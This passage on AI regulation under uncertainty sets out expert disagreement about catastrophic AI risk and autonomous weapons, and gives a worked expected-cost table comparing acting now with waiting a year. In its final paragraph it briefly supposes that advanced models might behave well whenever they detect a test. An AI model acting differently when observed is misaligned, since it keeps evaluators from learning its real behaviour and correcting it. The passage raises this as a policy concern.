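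Experts disagree just as deeply. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one said people wrongly dismiss it as impossible, while another said current methods don't lead to general AI at all. Disputes over autonomous weapons are often about *C* instead. A general who expects to lose a battle without such weapons may fully agree with campaigners about the risk and still oppose a ban.

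Waiting has value if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is on a dangerous course, and one year of research will show whether it is. A rule that costs $1 trillion a year for five years would prevent a catastrophe that would cause a $100 trillion loss. If AI is dangerous and nobody acts, the catastrophe has a probability *h* of happening during that first year.

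| Choice | Expected cost, in trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now, with no way to repeal it | 5 |
| Adopt it now, and repeal it after a year if AI proves safe | 1.4 |
| Wait a year, then adopt it for four years if AI proves dangerous | 0.4 + 9.6*h* |

Acting now is better than waiting if *h* is above about 10% when the government can repeal the rule, or above about 48% when nobody can. Governments therefore have a reason to act early against irreversible harm, but also a reason to wait if the regulation itself would be irreversible. Repealing a law doesn't always undo its effects, because a country may never recover a lost lead, and officials may want to keep their new powers.

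The example favours waiting because it assumes a year of research will settle the question. If researchers learn nothing in that year, waiting only adds to the risk. That could happen with superintelligence if models behave well whenever they detect a test. With autonomous weapons, governments learn something from every war, but manufacturers and armies also become more committed to the weapons each year, which makes a later rule harder to adopt.
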